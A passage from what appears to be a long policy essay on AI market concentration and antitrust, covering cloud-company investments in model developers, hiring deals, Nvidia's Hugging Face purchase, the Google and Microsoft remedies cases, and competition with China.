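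The investors also gained rights over the developers, though these rights varied by deal. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft was entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and for a time had an observer on OpenAI's board. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before releasing it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. Such terms stop the developer from using its best product to draw customers away from its investor.

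A stake in one developer can also give a cloud company a reason to shut out other developers. Suppose the company in the earlier example cuts off an independent developer, and 25% of that developer's customers switch to the company's own model. Averaged over all the developer's customers, the company gains $15 per customer and loses $20. But suppose another 30% switch to a partner's model, and the company earns $30 from each of them in cloud fees and its share of the partner's profit. That adds $9 to the average, bringing the gain to $24, so cutting the developer off becomes profitable. FTC staff listed the risk that partnerships might make cloud companies more likely to limit other developers' access to computing power as an area to watch.

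The partnerships also gave cloud companies sensitive information. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on that output. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. All three cloud companies develop models that compete with their partners', so a cloud company could learn which products were selling before deciding what to build.

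Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. The partnership may have kept the company from duplicating its partner's work, or it may have prevented a second research programme that would have tried something different.

### How the partnerships have changed

The exclusive arrangements have loosened considerably. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new cloud business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, but OpenAI promised at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI has also bought computing power from Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a specialist provider of AI computing.

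Ownership has become less exclusive too, since Amazon now also backs OpenAI and Microsoft owns part of Anthropic. A developer with several backers depends less on any one of them. But an investor that owns part of two competing developers gains less when one takes customers from the other, so it may prefer that they compete less.

No merger authority blocked any of the three partnerships. Britain's CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's British business was too small. It decided that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic for the deal to count as a merger. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA closed all three cases on jurisdiction, without deciding whether the partnerships were harmful.

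### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can get much of what a merger would give it without buying the other company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid to license its technology. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, a chatbot developer. Barnett cites press estimates of more than $1 billion for the Inflection deal and $2.5 billion for Character.AI. In such deals, the start-up survives but loses many of the people who would have built its next model.

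Merger law may not cover a deal in which a company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology, because the law applies when one company acquires shares, assets or control of another. Employees are free to change jobs, and a licence may not count as an acquired asset if the start-up can still license the technology to others. American companies must report large acquisitions in advance but may not have to report a hiring deal, so the authorities may learn of it only after the staff have moved.

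Authorities treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection differently. The CMA decided that hiring the team and acquiring its know-how amounted to a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's authority agreed that such a deal can be a merger, but could not review this one because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission closed its inquiry, and American authorities have looked into the Inflection and Character.AI deals without bringing a case.

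Barnett argues that these deals happen because models are expensive to build and start-ups without a large product may be unable to raise enough money. Inflection's researchers may well have achieved more with Microsoft's data centres than they could have alone. But an authority reviewing the deal as a merger could ask whether Microsoft might have supplied the same computing power under an ordinary contract and left an independent competitor in the market.

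### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Developers go to Hugging Face to find open-weight models and the software that runs them. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hugging Face does not make chips, so the deal leaves Nvidia's share of the chip market unchanged. But if the software on Hugging Face worked best with Nvidia's chips, rivals such as AMD would find it harder to win customers even with a better chip.

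Nvidia's incentive to shut out rivals could be strong because it earns so much from chips. At a gross margin of 70%, it would need about $18.5 billion of extra chip sales to recover the full price of Hugging Face. That is about 2.5% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on data centres and other lasting assets in 2026. Nvidia could therefore afford to lose much of Hugging Face's business if this protected its chip sales.

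Nvidia's ability to shut out rival chipmakers through the platform is more doubtful. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and offer it on another site, and companies such as Google and AMD have the money to support such a site. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people use open models, so it has a good reason to keep the platform popular. It seems more likely to disadvantage other chips subtly, such as through slower updates to their software, than to ban them outright.

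Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 and has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip, cloud and AI companies, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The US Justice Department's inquiry also covers Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, which make software for managing computing, and its deal to license technology and hire engineers from the chip start-up Groq. Officials are exploring whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, though an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. The wider investigation of Nvidia began under the Biden administration.

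The European Commission may not automatically review the deal. Under the main test, it reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. A second test lowers the EU figure to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in individual countries. Because both tests count sales, a platform that many developers use for free can be worth billions but sell too little to meet either.

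National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the Commission. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Italy can call in some deals below its usual thresholds, and it used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Commission approved the purchase in December 2024, but Nvidia challenged the referral in the EU's General Court, arguing among other things that it left companies too uncertain about which deals the Commission might review. A similar referral could bring the Hugging Face deal before the Commission, however low Hugging Face's European sales are.

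### Model developers that compete with their customers

A model developer, like a cloud company, can compete with its own customers. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models to companies that make coding tools, and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

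In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a competitor. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google instead hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its engineers and licensed its technology, a deal similar to Microsoft's with Inflection. Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply OpenAI, but Windsurf lost an important input while it was still independent.

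In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) expect most foreclosure by model developers to take less visible forms. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A developer could give its own applications faster answers, fewer errors or earlier access to new features while charging everyone the same price. A model that chooses which tools to use for a task could also favour its developer's tools.

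Besanson (2026), in a formal model also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when a developer would give its own application better service than its rivals get:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, m is the developer's profit on each customer of its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price a rival pays for access, ρ is the probability that the rival uses the developer's model, η is the percentage by which this probability falls if service gets 1% worse, and q is the quality of service the rival receives. The left side is the developer's gain from giving its own application better service, and the right side is the access revenue it loses as rivals leave. As in the cloud example, the developer has more reason to discriminate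 when its own product is very profitable, and less when rivals can easily leave.

The formula also shows why a gap in service is weak evidence of harm. The term 1 − S comes from improving the developer's own application, and only s comes from making rivals' service worse. If S is 30% and s is 10%, the terms are 0.7 and 0.1, so worse service for rivals accounts for an eighth of the gain. When a developer does worsen rivals' service, however, this also harms research. Each rival wins fewer customers, so it earns less from improving its own application and puts less effort into it.

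Besanson's model assumes a single supplier, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to sell AI models to businesses. Software that sends requests to several developers' models also makes it easier to switch between them. Besanson therefore expects foreclosure mainly where a company has built its product around one AI model's features. In a rough comparison of developers, he found that Google and OpenAI had the most incentive to foreclose, and that the risk of foreclosure by Anthropic was greatest in coding tools.

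### Proposals for non-discrimination rules

Ramzanali and Wheeler want lawmakers to treat models somewhat like railways and telephone networks, which had to serve competing customers on equal terms. Under their proposal, model developers could not discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, cut off a customer for competing with them, or use a customer's data to copy its product. These rules would have covered Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf. The European Commission recently chose not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services, so Europe has no such general rule for models either.

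Under a broad rule requiring developers to serve every competitor, a developer might have to sell access to its best model to a company that would use the answers to train a cheaper copy. That would reduce the reward for expensive research. Many customers also have alternatives, because the lead among the top three developers changes often and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind, although Ramzanali and Wheeler call those three dominant.

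Besanson and Celani propose a narrower version. It would apply only to a developer that many businesses cannot easily replace and that competes with them. Such a developer would have to give similar customers equal service and fair terms, and keep records of how its model chooses between tools. Auditors would send the same kinds of request from the same region, on the same service tier, and compare response times and refusals. If the developer's own applications did more than about 15% better over a week without a documented reason, such as running in the same data centre as the model, the auditors would investigate.

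### What American law requires

Lawmakers would probably have to create such duties, because American antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with its rivals. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, that courts are poorly equipped to set prices and terms, and that negotiations between competitors can help them collude. Barnett adds that *Trinko* rejected claims that a firm used its power in one market to gain an advantage in another, unless the firm is dangerously likely to monopolise the second market.

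The main exception comes from a 1985 case in Aspen, Colorado. A company that owned three of the town's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The court in *Trinko* kept this exception but treated it as near the limit of antitrust liability. Windsurf's case looks similar in one respect, since Anthropic had been selling to it voluntarily. But a plaintiff would also have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which would be hard when Windsurf could offer models from OpenAI and Google.

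*Trinko* leaves other kinds of conduct open to challenge. A company that is free to refuse a customer can still break the law by selling only to customers who buy a second product or avoid its competitors. If Nvidia did tie its scarce chips to purchases of other equipment, the Justice Department would have a more conventional case than one based on a refusal to sell.

The limits on duties to deal also make merger review more important. Once Nvidia owned Hugging Face, the Justice Department would struggle to challenge a decision by the company to stop supporting AMD's chips. Before the deal closes, the department can accept binding promises about access or ask a court to block the purchase.

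### Barnett's reply and how to test it

Barnett, who sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, thinks authorities are acting on harms that have not happened. He argues that OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up without Microsoft's money and computing power, and that critics of the deal should explain who else would have paid. He also points out that Microsoft invested in OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection, which makes more sense as a hedge than as a plan to dominate through one partner.

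The later history of Microsoft and OpenAI supports him, since any plan Microsoft had to capture the market through OpenAI failed. OpenAI licensed its technology to Apple, bought computing power from Microsoft's competitors and sold its products to businesses for less than Microsoft charged. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 75% of American chatbot use and Microsoft's Copilot had 9%, although Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and could put Copilot into Windows and Office.

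But OpenAI was tied to Microsoft's cloud for more than five years and was released only after it had become famous. A less successful developer might not get the same terms. Barnett's argument about money is also weaker now, because leading developers can raise far more from other investors than they could in 2019. His count of 648 AI companies in which large technology firms have invested is weak evidence about foreclosure, since most of those companies make applications or tools and do not train general-purpose models.

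The FTC could settle much of this dispute by comparing what developers with and without a cloud investor pay for the same chips, and how long they wait for them. Its 2025 study did not make this comparison because it did not collect data on the discounts that cloud companies negotiate privately with other customers. If independent developers wait longer even when they offer the same price, the foreclosure concern is well founded. If they get similar terms, and partners regularly move work to cloud companies that hold no stake in them, Barnett is probably right.

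An authority could test whether Anthropic had a financial incentive to cut off Windsurf by comparing the revenue Anthropic gave up with what it earned from Windsurf users who then moved to Claude Code. Anthropic's records should show both the number who moved and the earnings from them. If few moved, that would suggest Anthropic had little to gain from foreclosure and mainly wanted to avoid selling Claude to OpenAI. If many moved, other coding companies that depend on Claude would have more reason to worry about being cut off.

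## Conduct rules or breakup: American cases from IBM to Google

No American court has broken up a technology company for monopolisation since the division of AT&T in 1984, although people who make the argument from research usually assume in its third premise that enforcement means a breakup. The table lists the main attempts.

| Company | Sued | Breakup the government wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
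| IBM | 1969 | Several competing computer companies | Government dropped the case in 1982 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | Windows separate from other software | Judge ordered it in 2000, appeal court reversed him in 2001 |
| Google (search) | 2020 | Sale of Chrome, perhaps Android later | Judge refused in 2025 and imposed conduct rules |
| Meta | 2020 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won in 2025 |
| Google (advertising) | 2023 | Sale of its ad exchange, perhaps its ad server later | Judge refused in 2026 and imposed conduct rules |

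### IBM and the separate sale of software

In the 1960s IBM included software, training and engineering help in the price of a computer, so independent software companies had to charge for something IBM seemed to give away. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. Five months later, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services, and an independent software industry grew quickly in the following decade.

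Antitrust pressure probably brought IBM's decision forward, though nobody can say by how much. Supporters of enforcement often credit the lawsuit, and the timing supports them. IBM also knew before the suit that the department was investigating it. But the company had begun to study the change before the government sued, and it had a commercial reason too, because software was becoming expensive to write.

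The IBM trial began in 1975 and was still going in January 1982, when William Baxter, who had just settled the Bell case, dropped the government's suit. IBM was not broken up, but the long case may have made it more cautious. For its first personal computer, released in 1981, IBM used an operating system from Microsoft and let Microsoft sell the same system to other manufacturers. Some people attribute this to fear of another antitrust complaint, although IBM was also in a hurry.

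### Microsoft and the legal test for a breakup

By the late 1990s Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. In 2000 a trial judge found that it had illegally protected this monopoly, partly by closing off the channels through which Netscape's browser reached users. He ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems company and an applications company. In 2001 the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the main finding against Microsoft but reversed the breakup. The judge had not held a hearing on the evidence for a breakup or adequately explained why it was necessary.

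The D.C. Circuit also set out a test that judges still use. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains it in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Google search case. To hold a company liable, a judge need only find that its conduct "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to its monopoly, but breaking the company up requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

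Suppose a company has 90% of a market and would have had about 85% without its illegal contracts. The contracts helped it, so a judge can ban them. But a breakup would mostly take away a position the company won lawfully.

Google argued that the government had to prove that the company would have lost its monopoly without the illegal conduct. Mehta disagreed, because nobody can reconstruct how a technology would have developed otherwise, and such a strict test would reward a monopolist for shutting out rivals before they could show their potential.

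In 2004 the D.C. Circuit approved the conduct rules that replaced the order to break up Microsoft. It also upheld the trial judge's rejection of a tougher remedy that would have substantially reduced Microsoft's incentive to innovate. American courts therefore already consider research when they choose a remedy. They ask whether a particular order would discourage it, which is a much narrower question than whether to let a monopolist keep its monopoly profits.

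### Whether the Microsoft case made room for Google

Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, a few months after the government sued Microsoft. In the early 2000s almost everyone used Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, so Microsoft could have steered people to its own search engine or made Google run badly in the browser. Either would have been risky while a court was supervising the company.

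The evidence for this claim is thin and supports nothing stronger than Slater's "might". The conduct rules mainly protected software that could one day replace Windows as a base for other programs, which did not obviously include search engines. In 2006 Google complained that a new version of Internet Explorer would favour Microsoft's search engine, but the Justice Department saw no reason to act. Google kept growing anyway, because people preferred it and could easily reach it. Microsoft's managers may still have avoided things that no rule prohibited, but only they could know.

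### Google's payments for default placement

Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, and to about 95% on mobile phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained this monopoly through contracts that kept rivals out. Under these contracts, it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022.

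Paying for a good position is usually legal, as when a food company pays a supermarket for shelf space. The problem with Google's payments was the conditions attached to them. Suppose Google pays a phone maker $40 million a year if Google is the default on all its phones, but only half that rate per phone otherwise. If a rival gets the default on a tenth of the phones, the phone maker's income from Google falls from $40 million to $18 million. To make up that loss, the rival has to offer at least $22 million for phones on which Google was paying $4 million.

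Half of all American searches went through channels covered by the contracts. Rivals therefore received far fewer searches, especially unusual ones, and had less data for improving their results. Their weaker results gave phone makers another reason to choose Google.

The 2021 payments were larger than Alphabet's central AI research budget in 2025. A company can use its rents to keep rivals out as well as to pay for research, but people who defend concentration for the sake of research usually don't mention keeping rivals out.

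### What Mehta ordered

In September 2025 Mehta accepted some of the government's proposals and rejected the most severe ones.

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ban exclusive contracts | Yes, and partners may change their defaults every year |
| Sell the Chrome browser | No |
| Sell Android if competition has not recovered in five years | No |
| Ban payments for placement | No, but he may reconsider |
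| Share search index and user data with rivals | Yes, but less than the government wanted |
| Share advertising data | No |
| Supply rivals with search results and ads | Yes, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Make users choose a search engine from a list | No |
| Keep the order in force for up to ten years | Six years |

The proposal to make Google sell Chrome failed the Microsoft test. Chrome accounts for a fifth of American searches, but Google's control of it was not part of the illegal conduct. Google also owed much of its success to good results and steady investment, so Mehta could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and the browser depends on Google's data centres and security systems, so he feared that a buyer would end up with a much worse product. The government's own economist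 expected the sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals.

Mehta found the case for a payment ban stronger, but he worried about the companies that receive the money. Mozilla feared that losing the payments could put its Firefox browser out of business. Samsung and Motorola expected to have less to invest, and the Apple executive Eddy Cue said that Apple would be less able to create new products. These concerns are a version of the argument that concentration should be tolerated for the sake of research, with Google's rents paying for innovation at other companies.

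But Cue also accepted that the payments had discouraged Apple from building a search engine. The $20 billion may therefore have paid for some research at Apple while giving the company a reason not to do other research.

A ban on payments for default placement could even have helped Google at first. Apple would probably have kept Google as its default because customers prefer it, and Google would have saved tens of billions of dollars. So the toughest conduct rule proposed might have left Google with more money for research, at least for a few years.

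The data-sharing rule may have only modest effects on large rivals. Mehta's opinion cites a study estimating that, with Google's data, Bing's click-through rate on desktop would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. That would shift about 1% of the market. Smaller search engines have more to gain, and Bing may too on phones, where it is much weaker. Google's rivals still have to develop their own ways of ranking results, so both they and Google can still benefit from research.

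Such an order would be hard to get without a prior violation, since *Trinko* discourages judges from making companies deal with their rivals. Once a company has broken the law, a judge may go further to undo the benefit it gained from doing so.

### How AI entered the search case

The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at the first trial. Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots.

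This made Mehta more cautious about restricting Google. Venture capitalists had long refused to invest in search, but by 2025 companies were raising hundreds of billions of dollars for AI products that might replace some searches. Mehta thought these companies were better placed to challenge Google than any search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He was therefore more willing to let the default payments continue, and did not want to handicap Google in the competition over AI.

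His own findings give that optimism only limited support. Microsoft had added AI to Bing and believed its desktop search quality had caught up with Google's, yet no new phone maker or browser developer had made Bing its default. Neeva, a search engine built on AI, had closed for lack of distribution. Mehta acknowledged that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball".

AI also led Mehta to widen the order. He wanted to stop Google from using its power in search to win the market for AI assistants, so he banned exclusive contracts for its Gemini app as well. Google objected that AI products had not been part of the original case. Mehta cited the Microsoft litigation, in which the judge had extended the conduct rules to server software because it had become a new threat to Windows.

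The parties then spent months arguing over what counts as an AI product. The government wanted to include anything that uses generative AI, which would have covered features in Gmail and Google Photos. Google wanted a short list of specific products. Mehta chose a definition between the two in the court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that December. The order covers a product if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide range of subjects using publicly available information.

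AI developers can also receive Google's search data and results if they meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and have a plan to compete in or with search. Mehta requires them to show each year that they still qualify, so that a company can't collect the data and then abandon its plans. He expected established competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft to qualify easily.

Access to search results could matter a lot to an AI developer. A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, so a chatbot needs a good search engine to answer questions about recent events. Google owns the best one and sells a competing chatbot. The order therefore addresses one of the foreclosure risks in AI, even though the case began as a dispute about phones and browsers.

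### The search appeals

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Google wants the court to overturn the 2024 finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to keep the finding but reverse Mehta's decision on payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case make a similar request, arguing that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the benefits of its past conduct (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

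The two sides jointly asked the court to hear them as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. But they disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google says the government is demanding measures that go beyond what Mehta intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

### Google's advertising tools

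The second Google case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's ad server decides which advertisement fills each space. An ad exchange holds an instant auction among advertisers for that space. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. It also runs AdWords, through which many advertisers bid.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges. She also found that it had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, as the Justice Department's proposed judgment recounts. Publishers needed AdX to reach Google's advertisers, and Google made them use DFP to get full access to it. A rival could therefore lose publishers to Google even if it offered a better ad server.

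The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions, and perhaps sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all three in September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

Brinkema opposed a sale of AdX partly because it would be complex and no buyer had committed, although interested companies said they could not promise to buy AdX before examining it. She also thought a sale unnecessary because conduct rules could achieve the same result. According to Google's brief, the government's main economist had agreed, in reply to her questions, that well-designed and well-enforced rules would make a sale unnecessary. Montoya reports that Brinkema also accepted Google's argument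 that courts do not use breakups to deal with unlawful tying, and that she thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

The conduct rules are fairly detailed:

- Google must connect AdX to rival ad servers and to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning advertising space.
- DFP must work with other exchanges as well as it works with AdX, and share auction data with them in real time.
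- AdWords may not favour Google's own exchange and ad server when it places bids, unless this serves the advertiser's goals.

A monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years. The government had asked for fifteen.

The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) calls the ruling a significant victory and notes that Google's executives offered new concessions while testifying. In the search case, Google had also dropped some restrictions on its partners' use of rival AI products weeks before the remedies hearing, changing its behaviour before a court made it do so, as IBM did in 1969.

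The Justice Department has left open the possibility of an appeal over the breakup (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*), and Google is appealing. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are suing Google in New York and oppose its attempt to postpone the trial (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). If they win damages, Google will have to give up some of its past monopoly profits, which the conduct rules let it keep.

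### Meta, Amazon and Apple

The FTC sued Meta in 2020, claiming that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networking. It defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025. He found that people now use Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, and that many switch to TikTok or YouTube when either is unavailable. He concluded that Meta did not have a monopoly in a market that included those rivals.

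The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, so evidence about its position in 2012 or 2014 was not enough. This requirement protects companies in fast-changing markets and would make a monopolisation case against an AI developer very difficult, since the leading model changes every few months. The FTC has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the D.C. Circuit not to revive the case (Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

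Two large cases have yet to reach trial. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other websites and of pressing them to use its delivery service. The Justice Department accuses Apple of making it hard for iPhone users to switch to other phones, for example by restricting rival smartwatches and digital wallets. Neither case is about cloud computing or AI. The authorities have now lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

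### Whether the remedies are too weak

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges found that Google had broken the law and then let it keep the means of doing so. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. He thinks that Apple, Samsung and Verizon are rich enough to do without Google's payments. He also cites a 1961 Supreme Court decision that hardship to the defendant is no reason to deny the government an effective remedy. Mehta cited the same decision, but he was mostly concerned about hardship to other companies and their customers. Vaheesan's argument that companies can do without the payments holds for Apple but not for Mozilla.

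Montoya's criticism is more practical. When publishers objected to one of Google's advertising policies, Google tended to replace it with another that had a similar effect. Conduct rules deal with practices a judge already knows about, while separate ownership removes the reason to invent new ones. She expects setting up the supervision to take about a year, which leaves only five years of real enforcement.

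Bell's history supports her, because decades of conduct rules achieved less than the 1984 breakup. Advertising auctions may be even harder to supervise than telephone connections. Google told the court that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second, and the Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways outsiders would struggle to detect (ABC News). The monitor will at least have auction data, and could use it to check whether AdWords still sends an unusual share of its bids to Google's own exchange.

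Tosin Akintola argued against a sale in Reason, a libertarian magazine, saying that Google leads in advertising because it has the best product. He added that a buyer might invest less and provide a worse service, and that Alphabet would lose nearly $42 billion a year in revenue. His first claim is hard to reconcile with Brinkema's finding that publishers used DFP because they needed AdX, "not because they viewed it as a superior product". The revenue figure overstates the loss, because Google passes much of the money from ads on other companies' websites to those companies and would be paid for anything it sold.

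Akintola's point about the buyer is stronger, because Chrome and AdX would be harder to separate than Bell's local companies were. Conduct rules are then a reasonable first step, as long as the judge is willing to go further if they fail. Mehta has said that he will reconsider the payment ban if competition does not recover. If Google still holds nearly every important default in two or three years, despite the new freedom to switch, the critics will have been right about search.

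Investors do not seem to expect Mehta's ruling to do much damage to Google's profits from search. Alphabet's share price rose by 45% in the year after the ruling, according to ABC News. Enthusiasm for AI probably explains most of that rise, though, so it is weak evidence of the ruling's effect.

### The risk to corporate laboratories

The government did not ask a court in any of these cases to separate a company from its research laboratory. It came closest with an early proposal that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but it withdrew that proposal in March 2025. Mehta then refused even to make Google report its new investments to the authorities.

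Under the Microsoft test, courts are unlikely to order a company to sell a laboratory in future either. A judge could separate DeepMind from Google only after finding that owning it had contributed significantly to an illegal monopoly. Courts are most willing to order a sale when a monopoly came from an acquisition, but Google already dominated search when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and no authority has claimed that the purchase helped to keep rivals out.

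A more realistic danger is that conduct rules will reduce the profits that pay for research. If the two orders together cut operating profit by 10% from its 2025 level in the division that includes Google's advertising, Alphabet would lose about $14 billion a year. It could have covered that in 2025 by buying back fewer shares, but it is less able to absorb such a loss now.

The companies that gain from the orders may also do more research. OpenAI could use Google's search results to improve its chatbot, and a publisher that keeps more of its advertising income has more to spend on its own products. Nobody has measured these gains yet, and six years may be too short for some of them to appear. But the American courts have been choosing between different sets of conduct rules, so the studies of Bell's 1956 patent licences are a better guide to the orders' likely effect on research than the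 studies of breakups.

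## Rivalry with China and AI safety as further reasons to tolerate concentration

Someone who rejects the argument from research might still want antitrust authorities to leave large AI companies alone, either because the United States may need these companies to stay ahead of China or because a few developers may build powerful AI more carefully than many would. These reasons are hard to combine, because the first favours speed and the second favours caution. The safety reason also conflicts with the argument from research, which justifies concentration by the faster research it would bring.

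### Large firms and the rivalry with China

The rivalry argument is that only very large companies can pay for the data centres and researchers needed to lead in AI, and that if American courts weakened these companies, China would not weaken its own in return. The Defense Department made a similar argument in the 1950s for keeping AT&T whole. Later events give the argument some support, since much of the extra invention in telephones after AT&T's 1984 breakup was Japanese.

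The analysts Laskai and Foster reply that dependence on a few firms is itself a weakness. If a government relies on one supplier, a security breach or technical failure at that supplier affects everything that runs on its systems. The chip industry has the same weakness. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips. Most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims, so a blockade could cut off nearly every American developer at once.

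Having more companies does not automatically solve this. A government that buys models from both OpenAI and Anthropic still depends on the few cloud companies that serve them both.

### Chinese open-weight models

The American lead in AI has shrunk even though five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which suggests that size alone does not decide the contest with China. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and are now 4 to 6 months ahead, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

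One reason to tolerate concentration is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed in 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used deception to distill models on an industrial scale. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

Chinese developers therefore rely partly on American research, which suggests that American spending does advance the technology. But if others can copy the results, the spending gives the United States a lead of only a few months. Preventing copying would probably do more for that lead than protecting companies' profits would.

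Concentration could make distillation harder, because a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of several similar American models. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of protecting its newest model from distillation for six months. The chance that at least one model is distilled in that time is 10% with one developer and 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, if their chances are independent. However, developers could get much of the same protection without merging by sharing information about attacks.

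In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs see a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

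These findings weaken the case for tolerating high American prices to beat China, because high prices are one reason customers choose Chinese models. American open models would give those customers another option. If Congress only restricted the Chinese models, American developers would face less pressure on prices, and antitrust enforcement at home would matter more.

### A model of a race between developers

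*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a well-known mathematical version of the safety argument for concentration. It models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

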